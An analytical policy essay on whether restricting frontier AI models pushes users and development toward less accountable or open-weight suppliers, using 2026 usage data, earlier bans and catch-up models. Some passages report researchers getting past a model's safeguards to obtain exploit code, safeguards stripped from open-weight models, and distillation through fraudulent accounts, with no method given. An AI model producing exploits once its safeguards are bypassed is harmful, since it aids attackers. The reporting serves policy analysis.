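Whether a customer who leaves a closed model moves to someone "less accountable" depends on where the customer goes. A bank that switches from Claude to GLM on an American host still has a supplier that courts can reach and that can close its account. If the bank runs the weights itself, no supplier monitors its use, but regulators can still hold it responsible for what it does. The developer can't monitor a criminal who runs a copy at home, or take the model back. The claim that accountability falls is strongest in this last case, where a company's published safety policies make little difference once the weights are out.

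## When a frontier model is restricted, where do its users go?

People who lose access to a model can fall back on a weaker one from the same company, switch to a competitor, find a way around the rule or stop doing the work. Leakage is the amount of activity that moves to suppliers outside the rule, divided by the amount the rule removed. Relative risk is the risk of a unit of use with the new supplier, divided by its risk with the old one. A rule does more harm than good if

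leakage × relative risk > 1.

Suppose a rule stops 100 units of use and 30 of them reappear elsewhere, so leakage is 30%. If the new supplier is twice as risky, those 30 units carry as much risk as 60 of the original units, and the rule still prevents 40 units' worth. If the new supplier is four times as risky, they carry as much risk as 120, and the rule increases total risk. The rule breaks even when the new supplier is about 3.3 times as risky.

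Where users go matters as much as how many leave, and they may also split between competitors. If 20 of the 30 units go to a competitor as careful as the old supplier and 10 go to one four times as risky, the average relative risk is two.

### The restrictions of June 2026

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners. On 12 June, a US export-control directive barred all foreign nationals from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Its other models stayed on sale, according to a company statement reposted by Willison (2026).

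The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They prompted it to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

The next restriction came before a release, when two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had made such a request in advance. Quartz (2026) reported that there would be 20 partners and that the government was approving access one customer at a time. The limits had ended by 8 July, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), although a White House official disputed that OpenAI had needed anyone's approval.

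The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* that Anthropic agreed in exchange to look for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity. Fable 5 went back on sale on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension, but on worse terms. A new filter blocked more harmless coding requests. Until 7 July, subscribers could spend only half their weekly allowance on the model, and after that they had to buy credits to use it.

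### Many developers fell back on Opus 4.8

The best evidence on individual users comes from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can add the model's name as a label to the code changes it helps write. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) used these labels to follow 297 developers who had tried Fable 5 in the three days before the suspension. Over those three days, 82.3% of their Claude-labelled changes were labelled Fable 5. During the suspension, 0.9% were, and 74.6% were labelled Opus 4.8, the strongest Claude model still available.

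A developer who falls back on Opus 4.8 stays with Anthropic, so this isn't leakage. But these percentages cover only changes with a Claude label, so anyone who switched to GLM or an OpenAI model would not appear in them.

Claude-labelled changes did fall from 16.5% of everything these developers submitted in the three release days to 6.7% during the suspension, the same share as before Fable 5 came out. The drop could mean that many of them left for competitors, but they may just have gone back to their old habits after trying a new model for a few days. Hua cannot tell which agent, if any, helped with the other 93% of their changes.

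The developers kept working at about the same rate, averaging 4.8 changes a day before the release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 afterwards. They may not have missed Fable 5 much, since Hua estimates that access to it raised the proportion of changes accepted within a week by only 1.4 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. This is a weak measure of quality, because in a sample of the changes, 95% of those accepted were accepted by the developers who submitted them. If Opus 4.8 did most jobs almost as well, few users had a reason to switch to anything else.

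When Fable 5 returned, only 26.9% of the labelled changes named it. Another third had a Claude label without a model name, mostly because of one developer's custom settings. Excluding those changes, Fable 5's share was about 41%, still half of what it had been. All of the labelled changes came from people using Claude, so this drop is not evidence of leakage either. The new limits on Fable 5 probably explain part of the drop.

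### Shares on OpenRouter

*Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blog post about the suspension, compares companies' weekly shares of the text that customers sent to models through OpenRouter. Fable 5 was available for only part of the second week.

| Company | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June | Change, first week to last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai (GLM) | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% | +6.7 points |
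| Xiaomi | 12.3% | 14.3% | 14.3% | 15.1% | +2.8 points |
| OpenAI | 3.4% | 2.9% | 4.3% | 4.5% | +1.1 points |
| MiniMax | 12.0% | 15.6% | 11.6% | 11.3% | −0.7 points |
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% | −1.5 points |
| Tencent | 13.6% | 13.2% | 11.3% | 10.6% | −3.0 points |
| Google | 10.5% | 8.7% | 7.7% | 7.3% | −3.2 points |
| DeepSeek | 28.9% | 24.5% | 25.3% | 22.1% | −6.8 points |

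The post does not clearly show users leaving a restricted closed model for an open one. It concludes that GLM took most of the 3.1 percentage points of share that Anthropic lost after the second week, but that week is a poor starting point because the launch of Fable 5 had just raised Anthropic's share. Compared with the week before the launch, Anthropic lost only 1.5 points, and its traffic rose from about 4.6 trillion to 5.6 trillion tokens because OpenRouter's total traffic grew from about 24 trillion to 32 trillion.

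Google is a useful comparison because nobody restricted its models that month. It lost 3.2 points between the first week and the last, more than twice as much as Anthropic. DeepSeek, whose models are open, lost 6.8 points.

The timing of GLM's growth also suggests that the suspension didn't cause it. GLM-5.1, the older version, handled about 63 billion tokens a day in early June. In the first three full days without Fable 5, it handled between 36 and 50 billion a day, although two of those days were a weekend. Its traffic jumped to 232 billion only on 16 June, the day Z.ai announced GLM-5.2, according to the post. The new model is the simpler explanation, though it may have attracted more users than it would have with Fable 5 still on sale.

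The data are also rough. GLM-5.1's daily traffic amounts to nearly 2% of the total in the first week, but the table gives its developer, Z.ai, 0%. The eight companies' shares add up to almost 100% that week, leaving no room for Moonshot or Alibaba, so the table may cover only the most popular models.

Cheap models were gaining both before and after the suspension. Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, notes that DeepSeek, MiniMax, Tencent and Xiaomi already had the four most-used models on OpenRouter in the week of the suspension. Axios's top five in mid-July included the same four companies and Z.ai. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had a combined 29% of the traffic in the last week of June. By Taboga's count, which also includes xAI, closed models from the leading developers had 23% in the week of 20 July, almost three weeks after Fable 5 came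 back. The two counts are not strictly comparable, but they show no sign that the end of the suspension stopped the decline.

A fall in a model's share after a particular date is weak evidence that an event on that date caused it. Zhang and colleagues find that a model version's revenue share on OpenRouter drops by about 23% on average in the four weeks after a comparable rival appears, and by about 21% in the rare periods when none does.

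No one can calculate the leakage from these figures, because it is the traffic that left Anthropic because of the suspension divided by the traffic Fable 5 would have had, and both are uncertain. The traffic that left could be anywhere from almost nothing to about a trillion tokens a week, which is how far Anthropic's traffic in the last week of June fell short of what it would have been had it kept its 20.7% share. Three days of launch excitement are a poor guide to the traffic Fable 5 would have had.

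A lasting restriction would probably cause more leakage. On OpenRouter, half of the eventual change in a model's share usually takes five and a half weeks, so only about 29% of it would appear within 19 days. Customers who have lost a model altogether must switch faster than that, but many will choose whatever is easiest at first and look for something better later.

### Who is known to have moved?

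Z.ai tried to win over Anthropic's customers. It wrote on social media that "some frontier models can suddenly become unavailable" and presented its own as an alternative. Its shares rose by more than 30% on the Monday after the suspension, as investors reacted to both GLM-5.2 and the news about Anthropic.

Clear cases of companies that moved because of the suspension are much harder to find. Forkast's *Chinese AI models now capture up to 46%* describes businesses as "routing around" the American restrictions, but its evidence is market shares that would look much the same if the businesses were only saving money. Gordon's sources mostly predict that governments and companies will explore alternatives. Japan was considering OpenAI for its cyber defences, and moving from one closed American developer to another would add little risk.

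Price differences make it hard to tell whether a company that switched models did so because of the suspension. By Gordon's figures, DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost 93% less per output token than Fable 5, so a company that switched in June might have switched in August even without the suspension.

*Quantitative Analysis* reports that Forrester thought Anthropic's direct losses were limited because customers had had only three days to build Fable 5 into their systems. OpenAI's customers had even less reason to switch when GPT-5.6 was restricted, because most had never had access to it and could keep using the previous model.

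The suspension may have affected later purchases more than use in June. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge told Gordon that no government had previously ordered a developer to restrict a model by nationality, and that companies would reconsider building applications around a single model. A company with a second supplier ready can switch within hours if a model is restricted again. Some may also keep an open-weight model on their own machines, since no government can switch it off. Fear of a restriction would then cause leakage that continued after the restriction ended.

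### China in 2024 and Italy in 2023

Anthropic's customers still had Opus 4.8 in June 2026, whereas OpenAI's customers in China had nothing comparable two years earlier. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT there, but developers could reach its models through the API, which GZERO Media's *OpenAI blocks access in China* describes as a back door. In late June 2024, OpenAI told these users by email that it would start blocking traffic from unsupported regions on 9 July, according to Daily Sabah's *Chinese AI firms court OpenAI users as it plans API restrictions*.

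Chinese companies made competing offers almost immediately. TechNode's *Chinese AI firms try to win over OpenAI users with special offers* (2024) reports that Zhipu, now known as Z.ai, offered 150 million free tokens and a migration programme, and that Alibaba offered 22 million free tokens. Baidu promised customers extra tokens to match their OpenAI usage. Daily Mirror's *Chinese developers scramble as OpenAI blocks access in China* reports that Tencent gave new users 100 million.

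Leakage was probably much higher than in 2026, because anyone who obeyed the block had to find another supplier or stop. But while the offers show that competitors were eager, they don't show how many customers accepted. The offers also made a new supplier cheap just as the old one disappeared, so even a precise count of the people who moved couldn't separate the effect of the block from the effect of the low prices. The relative risk was not necessarily high, because customers who accepted an offer went to large, identifiable companies that ran the models themselves and could close accounts.

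When Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023 over privacy concerns, interest in tools for getting around the block rose. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared Italy with other EU countries. On the first working day of the ban, Google searches for VPNs, which can hide a user's location, rose by 52 points on a 100-point scale. Use of Tor bridges, an anonymity tool that is difficult to block, was about 9% higher over the week. OpenAI restored the service in late April.

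Someone who gets round a ban on ChatGPT with a VPN is still using ChatGPT, so this reduces the amount of use the ban removes and is not leakage to another supplier. If 40 of 100 users get round the ban, it removes the use of the other 60. If 18 of those 60 move to a competitor, leakage is 30%. Dividing by all 100 users would wrongly give 18%.

Studies of the ban disagree about how much it disrupted people's work. Kreitmeir and Raschky first found that Italian developers' software releases fell by about half for two working days. They replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which covers over 36,000 GitHub users instead of about 8,000. It finds no systematic effect on experienced developers' overall output and a brief rise in less experienced developers' output. In *Beyond Code* (2025), Bonabi, Bana and colleagues found an immediate 8.7% fall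 in productivity and warned that VPN use makes such estimates too low. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also ran on OpenAI's technology, kept working throughout the ban, so many programmers did not need a new supplier.

Anthropic's worldwide shutdown meant that foreign users could not get around the restriction with a VPN or a borrowed American account. Some of them probably would have done so if the company had been able to exclude only foreigners.

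### Do attackers move too?

Leakage among ordinary users is weak evidence about misuse. Suppose a restriction stops 1,000 people from using a model, 300 of them move to an open one, and five of the 1,000 are criminals. Leakage is 30% overall, but it is 100% for misuse if all five criminals move. Criminals have more reason than others to move, because the safeguards they want to avoid rarely affect anyone else.

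Open-weight models also have a higher relative risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards more easily. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek's updated R1 complied with malicious requests about 12 times as often as the American models. If compliance were all that mattered, R1 would be 12 times as risky, and leakage of only 8.5% would cancel the benefit of a restriction. The true ratio is probably lower, since a weaker model helps an attacker less with each request it answers.

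Other models could already produce the behavior that led to the June directive. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5, and that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Anthropic wanted the controls lifted, so it had an interest in this result. But if the result is right, withdrawing Fable 5 did almost nothing to stop this kind of misuse, because an attacker could do the same thing with another model.

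On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to models. The centre considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel.

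This shows that attackers use open models, but not that safeguards on closed models drove them there. Low cost would be enough to explain their choice. An automated attack on thousands of targets uses many tokens, so criminals have the same reason as other customers to choose a cheap model. Some of them might never have attacked anyone at closed-model prices, in which case their attacks are new activity, not leakage. The June restrictions are an unlikely cause, because the rise began about two months after Fable 5 returned.

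Resold access is ambiguous too, because a criminal who buys someone else's account may want a discount or a way around identity checks and bans. If the account is for a closed model, the buyer still prefers that model despite its safeguards, so the safeguards have not pushed the buyer to an open one.

Attackers who choose open models to avoid safeguards should behave differently from those who choose them to save money. If safeguards were the main reason, attackers should choose open models even when a closed one costs the same, and more of them should do so soon after a closed developer tightens its filters. If they mainly wanted to save money, their choices should follow prices, as other customers' do. Closed developers could supply part of this evidence by reporting what happens after they ban an account, but they can't see what users do after leaving.

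*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that nobody can monitor open-weight models centrally or easily track their use. It also counts thousands of open text models that people have modified to disable safeguards. That is good evidence of demand for unguarded models, though some of that demand comes from researchers and from people tired of refusals. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting open models would push risk into less visible places, and cites the spread of compressed copies and the use of foreign providers. Both also have ordinary explanations, since compressed models run on cheaper hardware and foreign providers often charge less.

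## Does regulating frontier developers move AI development elsewhere?

Moving AI development takes longer than switching models, which a customer can do in an afternoon, because someone has to assemble researchers, money and a great many chips where the regulation doesn't apply. When a developer loses a customer, development moves elsewhere only if the customer's money pays for research that the new supplier would not otherwise have done.

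Regulation can move AI development elsewhere if companies relocate, researchers take jobs elsewhere, or investors fund other developers. Development can also shift without anyone moving, because followers keep working while the regulated leaders wait. Most of the debate is about followers catching up, but the threat that companies will leave comes up whenever a legislature considers a new law.

### Companies, researchers and money

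Existing safety laws cost developers too little to make relocating worthwhile. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025) puts the cost of laws like California's SB 53 at about 1% of a training run, most of it in complexity, staff time and delay. A further round of rules, with outside audits and location tracking for chips, might add another 1%. If American developers could train a model ten times as large as China's best without these rules, they could train one about 9.8 times as large with them. These are a blogger's estimates, made after asking people who work at the laboratories, but they would have to be too low by a factor of ten or more to change the conclusion.

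Moving would also be expensive and might not free a developer from regulation. A developer can't take its data centres with it, and the only sure way to escape the EU's AI Act is to give up European customers. A developer that moved to China would face American limits on chip exports.

Researchers can move more easily than data centres, but pay probably drives far more of their moves than regulation does. Meta offered individual researchers as much as $1 billion, according to Astral Codex Ten. A long pause might be different, because some researchers would leave if they could no longer work on the best models. But most of the obvious employers would be under the same pause, and those in China are short of chips. Still, researchers take what they know with them, so even a few departures could help a follower disproportionately.

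Investors could in principle move their money to developers that a rule doesn't cover, but the sums involved are very unequal. Taboga cites reports that Moonshot was seeking a stock market listing at a valuation of about $30 billion. Anthropic has more than four times that amount in cash.

### China's shortage of chips

AI development that leaves the United States still needs computing power, and estimates of how much China has are low. In its May 2026 paper on competition with China, Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also cites an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if it tightened its controls. Astral Codex Ten reports figures from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, on how much computing power each country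 would add in 2026. The United States would add 31 times as much as China without smuggling, ten times as much with smuggling at its usual rate, and about twice as much if the US government let Nvidia sell good chips to China.

Supporters of chip controls chose these figures, and not everyone thinks the shortage is decisive. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* points out that the gap between the two countries' best models has shrunk from 12–14 months to two or three despite the controls. Brookings says efficiency is much more central to research at Chinese laboratories than at American ones, largely out of necessity. The shortage also limits what a laboratory can do with a good model. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* argues that China may match individual American models for now, but that America can run far more copies of its own across the economy.

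Chinese companies have moved training abroad to get around American limits on chip sales. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their main models in Southeast Asian data centres, on chips that the United States won't let them buy at home. According to Anthropic, this is possible because American law covers the sale of chips but not remote access to them. In July 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that Moonshot had used servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips in Thailand. The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic’s Fable to build Kimi K3* describes this as a breach of export rules. So training does move when a rule makes an essential input unavailable, but in these cases the developers stayed in China.

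### What happened after SB 53 and the AI Act

Anthropic and OpenAI have kept their headquarters in San Francisco since SB 53 took effect in January 2026. This is weak evidence that regulation doesn't drive companies away, because the law requires little of them and nominally covers developers outside California too. It is even harder to learn from the EU, because it had few developers near the frontier to lose apart from Mistral, and no one can count the companies that never started there.

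Europeans have sometimes received American models late or not at all. Google opened its chatbot Bard to Americans and Britons in March 2023 but to the EU only in July, after Ireland's data protection authority raised concerns. Meta's licences for Llama 4, and for the versions of Llama 3.2 that process images, excluded companies based in the EU. Privacy law probably mattered more than the AI Act in both cases, since the Act's duties for general-purpose models began only in August 2025. Some European use may have moved to other models, but both companies continued to develop theirs in America.

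Developers could also stay where they are and train smaller models. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) warns that a rule triggered by a fixed amount of training computation rewards developers for staying just below that amount. They can still make a model more capable by distilling another model into it, building on an existing model or letting it compute for longer when it answers. If many developers did this, many training runs would fall just under the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations and few just above it. Public data might not reveal this pattern, because many figures for training computation are rough estimates by outsiders.

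To stay under the threshold of 10²⁵ operations, a frontier developer would have to stop training frontier models. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) puts GPT-5's training compute at about 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, so OpenAI would have had to cut its training run by 85%. R1's base model used a third of the threshold, which is too far below it to look like avoidance. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that by the end of 2028, 165 models will have passed 10²⁵ operations and 81 will have passed 10²⁶, the threshold in SB 53. That forecast extends past trends and doesn't account for developers possibly changing their behavior to avoid the rules.

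### Lessons from pollution

Economists have studied displacement for much longer in environmental policy. The pollution haven hypothesis holds that strict rules at home push dirty industries to countries with lax ones. The effects they find are mostly real but small:

- The economist Rema Hanna found in 2010 that tighter American air-quality rules led the multinationals they covered to increase their foreign assets by 5.3% and their foreign output by 9%. The firms did not particularly favour developing countries.
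- Arik Levinson and Scott Taylor (2008) studied American trade with Canada and Mexico from 1977 to 1986. For the average industry, rising regulatory costs accounted for about 10% of the growth in trade.
- Antoine Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2022) found no evidence that the EU's carbon market led multinationals to shift emissions out of Europe between 2007 and 2014.

Effects can be larger within a country than between countries, because a factory that moves to the next county keeps the same customers, suppliers and national laws. Michael Greenstone (2002) found that American counties under the strictest air-quality rules lost about 590,000 jobs in polluting industries over 15 years, compared with other counties.

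These figures suggest that modest compliance costs rarely cause an industry to leave, but they aren't leakage rates, which would also require knowing how much activity the rules removed at home. AI development's dependence on scarce chips should help keep it in place, while developers' ability to serve customers from another continent should make it more mobile. Unlike a steel mill in a country with lax rules, an AI follower there may get its technology from its regulated competitors. A pause is also a much stronger measure than a compliance cost, so the pollution studies provide little evidence about its effects.

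### Does slowing the leader slow the followers?

Opponents of strict rules say that America would lose its lead if it slowed down. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) cite Vice President JD Vance's worry that if America paused, its people might end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." The two law professors think this gets the competition backwards, because knowledge about AI leaks so quickly that a leader who speeds up often speeds up its competitors too.

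Their best example is o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. OpenAI revealed little about how it worked, but its release in September 2024 showed competitors that the approach succeeded at scale, so they knew where to put their effort. DeepSeek released R1 four months later. US developers also learn from Chinese ones. After R1, Meta reportedly set up teams to work out DeepSeek's techniques. DeepSeek had itself built smaller versions of R1 on Meta's Llama.

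If followers depend on the leader this much, a country could slow the whole field by slowing its own companies. The Substack post *America First* makes this argument and concludes that the United States might not need a treaty. It acknowledges that this is speculation and that its evidence for the link between Chinese and American progress is mostly "a few interesting tweets". It also notes that Chinese laboratories have invented techniques that American ones now use. The post has no estimate of how much of each foreign model's ability comes from American models, but says one would be useful.

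### The distillation allegations

The most detailed claims that Chinese laboratories depend on US models come from Anthropic. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accused three laboratories of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. It said the laboratories targeted Claude's strengths, including programming, tool use and step-by-step reasoning. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the laboratories allegedly used resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

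When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. If this account is right, MiniMax badly wanted the newest model's answers and would have missed them during a pause. Chiacu reported for Reuters that Kratsios said in July that Moonshot had also distilled Fable to develop Kimi K3. Fable 5 was on sale for only about 18 days before K3's launch, so its answers probably could have shaped only the last stages of K3's training.

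The numbers don't show how much the laboratories gained. If the 16 million exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens each, they would total about 32 billion tokens, or 0.2% of what DeepSeek used to train R1's base model. Copying on this scale can't replace ordinary training, although a small amount of good data late in training can teach a particular skill. Taboga considers the effectiveness and cost of distillation unresolved. Anthropic had a reason to stress the laboratories' dependence, because it was arguing that their progress did not prove chip controls useless. Outsiders can't check the account records behind its accusations.

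Copying may work less well for long tasks than for short ones. A model that imitates an expert learns what to do in the situations the expert reached. After a mistake, the model may be in a situation the expert never showed it, so it is more likely to make another. *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) calls this mismatch between the expert's situations and the model's a central challenge in learning by imitation. Even if one mistake doesn't make others more likely, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes about 90% of ten-step tasks but only about 37% of hundred-step tasks.

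One remedy is to let the student attempt the task and have the expert take over from wherever the student ends up. This requires continuing access to the expert, so it would make followers more dependent on the leader. Closed developers also hide most of their models' reasoning to make copying harder. But *CoT-Proxy* (2026) found that a student trained only on a stronger model's actions, without its reasoning, still learned to carry out long tasks. Followers can also use reinforcement learning, which needs no expert but does need a lot of computing power, so the chip shortage limits this route too.

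### A four-month lead and a six-month pause

Suppose a developer of closed models is four months ahead of a developer of open-weight models, and both are improving at the same speed. The leader then stops improving its models for six months but keeps selling the ones it has.

If the follower has made all of its progress alone, the leader's pause doesn't slow it down. It catches up after four months and is two months ahead when the pause ends. If both then work at their old speed, the former leader stays two months behind unless it can learn from the follower.

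The result changes if the follower has been learning from the leader. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models the follower's speed as the sum of two parts:

speed = a + δG,

where a is the speed of its own research, G is the gap and δ is the fraction of the gap that it closes each month by learning from the leader. When the leader stops, G shrinks, and so does the help that the follower gets. It catches up after ln(1 + δG₀/a)/δ months, where G₀ is the gap at the start of the pause. The table applies this to the four-month lead. Distances are in months of normal progress.

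| Share of the follower's progress that came from the leader | Follower catches up after | Leader's position after six months |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 months | 2 months behind |
| 50% | 5.5 months | 0.2 months behind |
| 58% | 6 months | Level |
| 94% | 12 months | 0.8 months ahead |

With 94% dependence, the leader's advantage also grows back after the pause, to about 3.2 months within half a year, because the follower's own research is too slow to keep up. The leader could have stayed ahead throughout by continuing at 6% of its normal speed, though its lead would have become very thin. With 50% dependence, it would have had to continue at half speed to stay ahead.

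The 94% is Gan's estimate, which assumes that a follower four months behind would take 12 months to catch up. The 12-month figure is a judgment by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A faster catch-up would imply less dependence.

Hacking skills provide a little evidence that followers need access to the leader's models. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, so followers had little chance to learn from it, and by October open models were somewhat further behind on hacking than on general ability. But the leaders had also made an unusually large jump in hacking, which could also explain the gap. Chinese laboratories clearly both learn from American ones and have ideas of their own, so the middle of the table seems more plausible than the top row. In that case, a six-month pause would be risky for a leader who insists on staying ahead, and a two-month pause would be fairly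 safe.

A long pause can shrink the leader's advantage because the follower keeps adding chips. In Gan's main scenario, the leader starts six months ahead and the follower would need 12 months to catch up. If both pause for two years and the follower then secretly resumes, it would need 5.7 months. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would need 4.4 months at the outset. Gan also finds that some domestic safety rules make the leader's own AI less dangerous but increase the danger worldwide, because they slow the leader just as a less careful follower is reaching dangerous abilities. This is the most serious form of the leakage claim, but it depends on Gan's assumption that the follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader.

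A rule that delays only releases should push little AI development elsewhere, because the leading developer gets further ahead while its followers have nothing new to copy. But such a rule does little to slow frontier development.

### The fight over Chinese open models in July 2026

After Kimi K3 came out, reports suggested that some American officials wanted to stop American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July, more than 200 companies and organisations responded with an Nvidia-led open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The letter warned that premature restrictions on open models could "drive innovation overseas". It also defended distillation as a common and legitimate technique, and asked the government to address unlawful copying through narrower laws. Google and OpenAI signed later, over the weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic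 CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*.

The signatories also argued that regulation would cause leakage, by burdening open developers and moving development abroad. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) likewise warns that rules that penalise open models would hand leadership in them to other countries. This is plausible, because an American restriction would not stop Moonshot or DeepSeek from releasing more open models.

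Anthropic had not signed, and some people accused it of wanting a ban. Amodei replied that Anthropic had never advocated one. He argued that a ban on business use would not stop criminals, because they are unlikely to be legitimate American companies. He said his main fear was an authoritarian government having the most powerful AI, whether or not it published the weights. He wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, as well as the chip controls and action on distillation that he called for again in September.

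David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, was among those who accused Anthropic of using safety to defend its business. Stokel-Walker (2026) renewed the charge in November in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, pointing out that the big American laboratories were warning of risks just as cheaper Chinese models eroded their commercial advantage. The conflict of interest is real, but Anthropic opposed a ban on Chinese models, even though a ban would have helped it more directly than chip controls or limits on distillation. It also asked for tests that would apply to its own models.

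The other side had interests too, since Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon all earn money when people run open models. Artzi (2026) complains in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that self-interest on all sides has kept the debate shallow. OpenAI's position was mixed. Truth on the Market reports that a few days before OpenAI signed the letter, Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, had called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in the frontier. Since nearly everyone in the dispute has a stake in the outcome, it makes more sense to judge each proposal by what it would do than by who supports it.

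### Which proposals would reduce leakage?

Testing open and closed models alike would remove one reason for customers to switch to open ones, since switching would no longer avoid the rule. The rule would work best if hosts and cloud companies could offer only models that had passed, because American courts can enforce the rule against them. The best objection is that a testing rule can't bind someone who downloads a model from abroad. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective and would need China's agreement. Blocking the files would also be legally difficult. Truth on the Market notes that the main American law on economic emergencies exempts informational materials, and that courts used this exemption to block some of the restrictions on TikTok in 2020.

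Chip controls directly restrict followers' own research, which lets them overtake a leader that has slowed down. In Gan's model, a follower with fewer chips takes almost three times as long to catch up as one with equal computing power. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work once weights are public, but only at the right points. The strongest objection is that controls delay followers for a while and then stop working. CEPA, a Washington think tank, expects China to reach advanced AI within a few years whatever America does. Truth on the Market cites a study of earlier American export controls, introduced in 2007, which reduced Chinese imports at first but also led the affected firms and their suppliers to spend more on research and file more patents. A delay of a few years would still be valuable if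 the purpose is to allow a pause of several months.

Action against distillation would help if followers rely on it heavily. In the 94% case, halving the rate at which the follower learns from the leader would stretch the catch-up time from 12 months to almost 19. This policy would also regulate company conduct without restricting open publication. But followers could still read papers, hire researchers and see that a new approach works, so it would reduce only part of the learning. Resellers replace banned accounts quickly, and distillation can look much like heavy ordinary use, so strict enforcement could burden honest customers while determined copiers got through.

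The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a safe harbour to win users back to American models. Developers would get some protection from antitrust law so that they could cooperate on security. In return, they would publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, once these passed independent risk tests. Use would then move to developers that American courts can reach. However, publishing good weights regularly would also help foreign followers, and nobody could withdraw a dangerous model after its release. The proposal would therefore do more to limit the shift of use abroad than the shift of development, which it might make worse.

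Sharing all research findings could in theory slow the race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three competing laboratories that take 18 months to go from AI that automates programming research to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule, they would take 69 months. They would slow to the same pace if every laboratory published its findings immediately, because none could get ahead. Gan adds that real releases come late, leave much out and reach foreign rivals, so scheduled releases of weaker models would not have this effect. The model also shows leakage among closed developers. If only one slows down, the others slow only part of the way, so a rule should cover at least all the American leaders.

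An American ban on developing more advanced AI would carry the greatest risk of leakage. A pause of a few months can end before followers catch up, but under a permanent ban, any follower that does some research of its own eventually gets ahead. Supporters could reply that followers would be much slower without American models to learn from, and that the time gained might be worth the risk. That is a reasonable bet for a year or so if followers depend heavily on those models. It gets worse as China acquires more chips, and it fails if China never agrees to stop.

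An international agreement would address the cause of the problem, since the followers would stop too. Gan finds that keeping such an agreement can be in both countries' interest as long as each has time to respond if the other cheats. That time shrinks as computing power grows. In Gan's example, cooperation holds for about 19 months, or almost 32 if monitoring costs half as much. If monitoring costs twice as much, cooperation is not worth starting. Gan invented the inputs for illustration, so the direction of these results matters more than the number of months.

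The best objection to an agreement is that parties could cheat. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for agreements and ways of checking them. Only four set limits on computing, and the most training computation they would allow for a model ranges from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. A low limit is hard to police. According to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, someone could secretly train a model of 10²⁵ operations with $31 million of hardware, spread over clusters too small to be covered by any proposed registration rule. At 10²⁶ operations, the hardware would cost $3.8 billion and include about 75,000 chips, which would be much harder to buy and power unnoticed. An agreement that covered only the largest training runs would therefore be easier to verify, but it would let followers catch up to the limit.

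Of these measures, common tests and chip controls seem the most useful for a country that wants to regulate its own developers soon. If the tests also apply to companies that host models, users gain less by switching to an unregulated model. Chip controls make it harder for trailing developers to catch up during a delay. Neither measure would keep a long pause safe without China's agreement.
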